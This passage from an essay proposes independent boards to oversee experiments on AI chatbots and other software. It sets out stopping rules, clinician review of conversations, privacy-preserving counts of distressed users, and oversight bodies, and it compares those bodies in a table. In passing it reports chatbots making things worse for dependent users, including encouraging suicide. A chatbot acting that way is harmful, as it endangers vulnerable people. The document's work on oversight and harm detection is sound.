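A board that looks at the results often will sometimes see a difference that is only chance. If it checks ten times and stops whenever a result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, it will raise a false alarm in about 19% of trials of a harmless treatment. Boards therefore fix a stricter threshold in advance, and that threshold is the stopping rule. When events are fairly uncommon, a simple version for two arms of equal size is to stop if

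(b − a) / √(a + b) > 3

where a is the number of people harmed in the control arm and b is the number in the new arm. The bottom of the fraction is roughly how far apart the two counts would typically drift by chance.

Suppose a provider tests shorter summaries for ten working days, with 20,000 clerks in each arm. During the test, 1.9% of clerks with the old summaries make a serious mistake, compared with 2.9% of those with the shorter ones, or 38 clerks a day compared with 58. After two days the counts would be around 76 and 116, and the formula gives 2.9. After three days they would be around 114 and 174, and the formula gives 3.5, which is high enough to end the test after three days instead of ten. This only works if employers recheck claims promptly and report the mistakes. They don't have to name any clerk, because the board only needs to know which version each one had.

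A software company can stop a test on weaker evidence than a hospital can, because it can repeat the test next month, while a false alarm in a drug trial may end the development of a useful medicine. If it stopped at 2 instead of 3, the test of short summaries would typically end after a single day, but a false alarm would stop roughly one harmless test in ten. The stopping rule can also be part of the software, so that the new version switches itself off and only the board can turn it on again, whereas medical boards usually have to ask for a trial to be stopped.

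None of this works for rare harms, because small tests can't detect them by counting. In the earlier example of a test on 1% of users, about 50 dependent people in the control arm and about 60 in the new arm would suffer a serious crisis or loss. The formula gives 1.0 for that difference. But 110 cases are few enough for clinicians to read the conversations, without knowing which version was replying, and mark the ones in which the chatbot made things worse. If they marked ten, all from the new version, chance alone would explain that only about once in a thousand times. Reading removes most of the cases that had nothing to do with the chatbot, which hide the difference in a simple count.

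The board should pause the test after a single case of the most serious harms, such as a chatbot encouraging someone to attempt suicide.

Before anyone can review cases, someone has to find them. OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress in early 2025, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it now looks for discussions of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a 1% test on a service with 800 million weekly users would include 5,600 such people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it already has. A provider that can't staff a panel for a test in the critical tier shouldn't run the test.

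### Finding dependent users without spying on them

To protect dependent users in particular, a board would want to know who they are. A provider could make a fair guess from their conversations, but such profiling can be abused. The Zurich researchers instructed an AI model to infer each person's age, ethnicity and politics from old posts, and falsely told it that these people had given informed consent. A list of lonely or unstable customers would also be valuable to anyone selling them something.

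A provider can learn most of what a board needs to know without such a list. It already knows which accounts belong to an employer or a school. For everyone else, it can count conversations instead of people. Software flags a conversation that shows distress, records which version was replying, and removes the account details before adding the conversation to the total. If a clinician has to read the text, another program can remove names first, although a long personal story may still identify its author. These counts can't show someone becoming more dependent over several weeks, so to study that the provider needs volunteers who have agreed to let researchers follow them.

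People can also identify themselves. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. A provider could ask anyone who sets this up whether they want to stay out of tests. Some people in the worst trouble will never name a contact, so the board should still assume that every test open to the public includes such people.

### Four objections

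Review delays improvements, which is a serious drawback in the critical tier. A month's delay to a change like OpenAI's October 2025 update, which improved replies to people in distress, could do more damage than a month of bad experiments. So a provider should be free to release an urgent safety fix at once and have the board examine it within days. To keep providers from using this exception to avoid ordinary review, it should cover only a return to earlier behaviour or a change that clinicians have endorsed in writing.

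University committees routinely handle the risk of leaks, which companies will also raise as an objection to outside reviewers. Zurich's rules bind every member to secrecy and require outside experts to sign a confidentiality undertaking. A register can give the purpose and dates of a test immediately and the details some months later, when competitors will already have seen the product.

Capture by the company is harder to prevent, because whoever pays a board can usually replace it. The regulator could reduce this risk by assigning an accredited board to each company, collecting the fees itself and fixing the members' terms. The company would have to publish every case in which it overruled the board. Members may still favor the company because they hope for other work in the industry. They may also be too cautious and refuse any experiment that involves dependent people, because a board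 is more likely to be blamed for allowing an experiment than for preventing one. Prisoners lost access to HIV drug trials because of that kind of caution. Boards should therefore have to give reasons for refusing as well as for approving.

The last objection follows from Meyer's argument. If a test needs approval and a launch doesn't, some companies will launch without testing, and more people will get the bad versions. This is a good objection to the DETOUR bills and to most proposed rules for experiments. The remedy is to require approval for the change itself, whether the provider tests it or launches it. A provider that wanted to give every clerk shorter summaries would then need the same approval as one that wanted to try them on 1% of clerks, and a small test would be the easiest way to get it. This adds less work than it seems to, since most launches follow a test that the board has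 already reviewed.

Companies could still split a large change into small ones that each look harmless, as OpenAI did by accident with the GPT-4o update. So the board should judge the combined version that users will get.

### The bodies and the user's own choices compared

Users' own choices are the best way to let them refuse an experiment without loss, while review bodies are the most independent and the best able to stop one. A reviewer can require the company to offer users a choice but can't make that choice for each person.

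| Body or measure | Refuse without loss? | Independent judge? | Rare harm noticed and stopped? | Hundreds of tests a month? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own reviewers | Only if they require it | No | They could notice first, but may not be free to act | Yes |
| Board with outside members | Only if it requires it | Partly, if its vote binds | Only if it sees live results | The riskiest few |
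| Accredited outside board | Only if it requires it | Mostly, if the company can't choose it | Seldom, as it relies on reports | The riskiest few, plus a sample |
| User representatives | For the group, not each person | Yes, but they may lack expertise | Somewhat, through complaints | No |
| Regulator with a register | Only if the law requires it | Yes | Late | Yes to record them, no to read them |
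| Monitoring board | No | Yes, if its members have no stake | Yes, if it reads the serious cases | The riskiest few |
| Notice, before or after | Only if it comes with a choice | No | Somewhat | Yes, if notices stay few |
| Opt-out | Yes, until the general release | No | No | Yes |
| Opt-in group | Yes | No | Unlikely | For some tests |
| Paid volunteers | Yes | Sometimes | Only if researchers stage the harm | No |
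| Stable version | Yes, while it lasts | No | No | Yes |
| Warning of retirement, export of data | No, but leaving gets easier | No | No | Yes |
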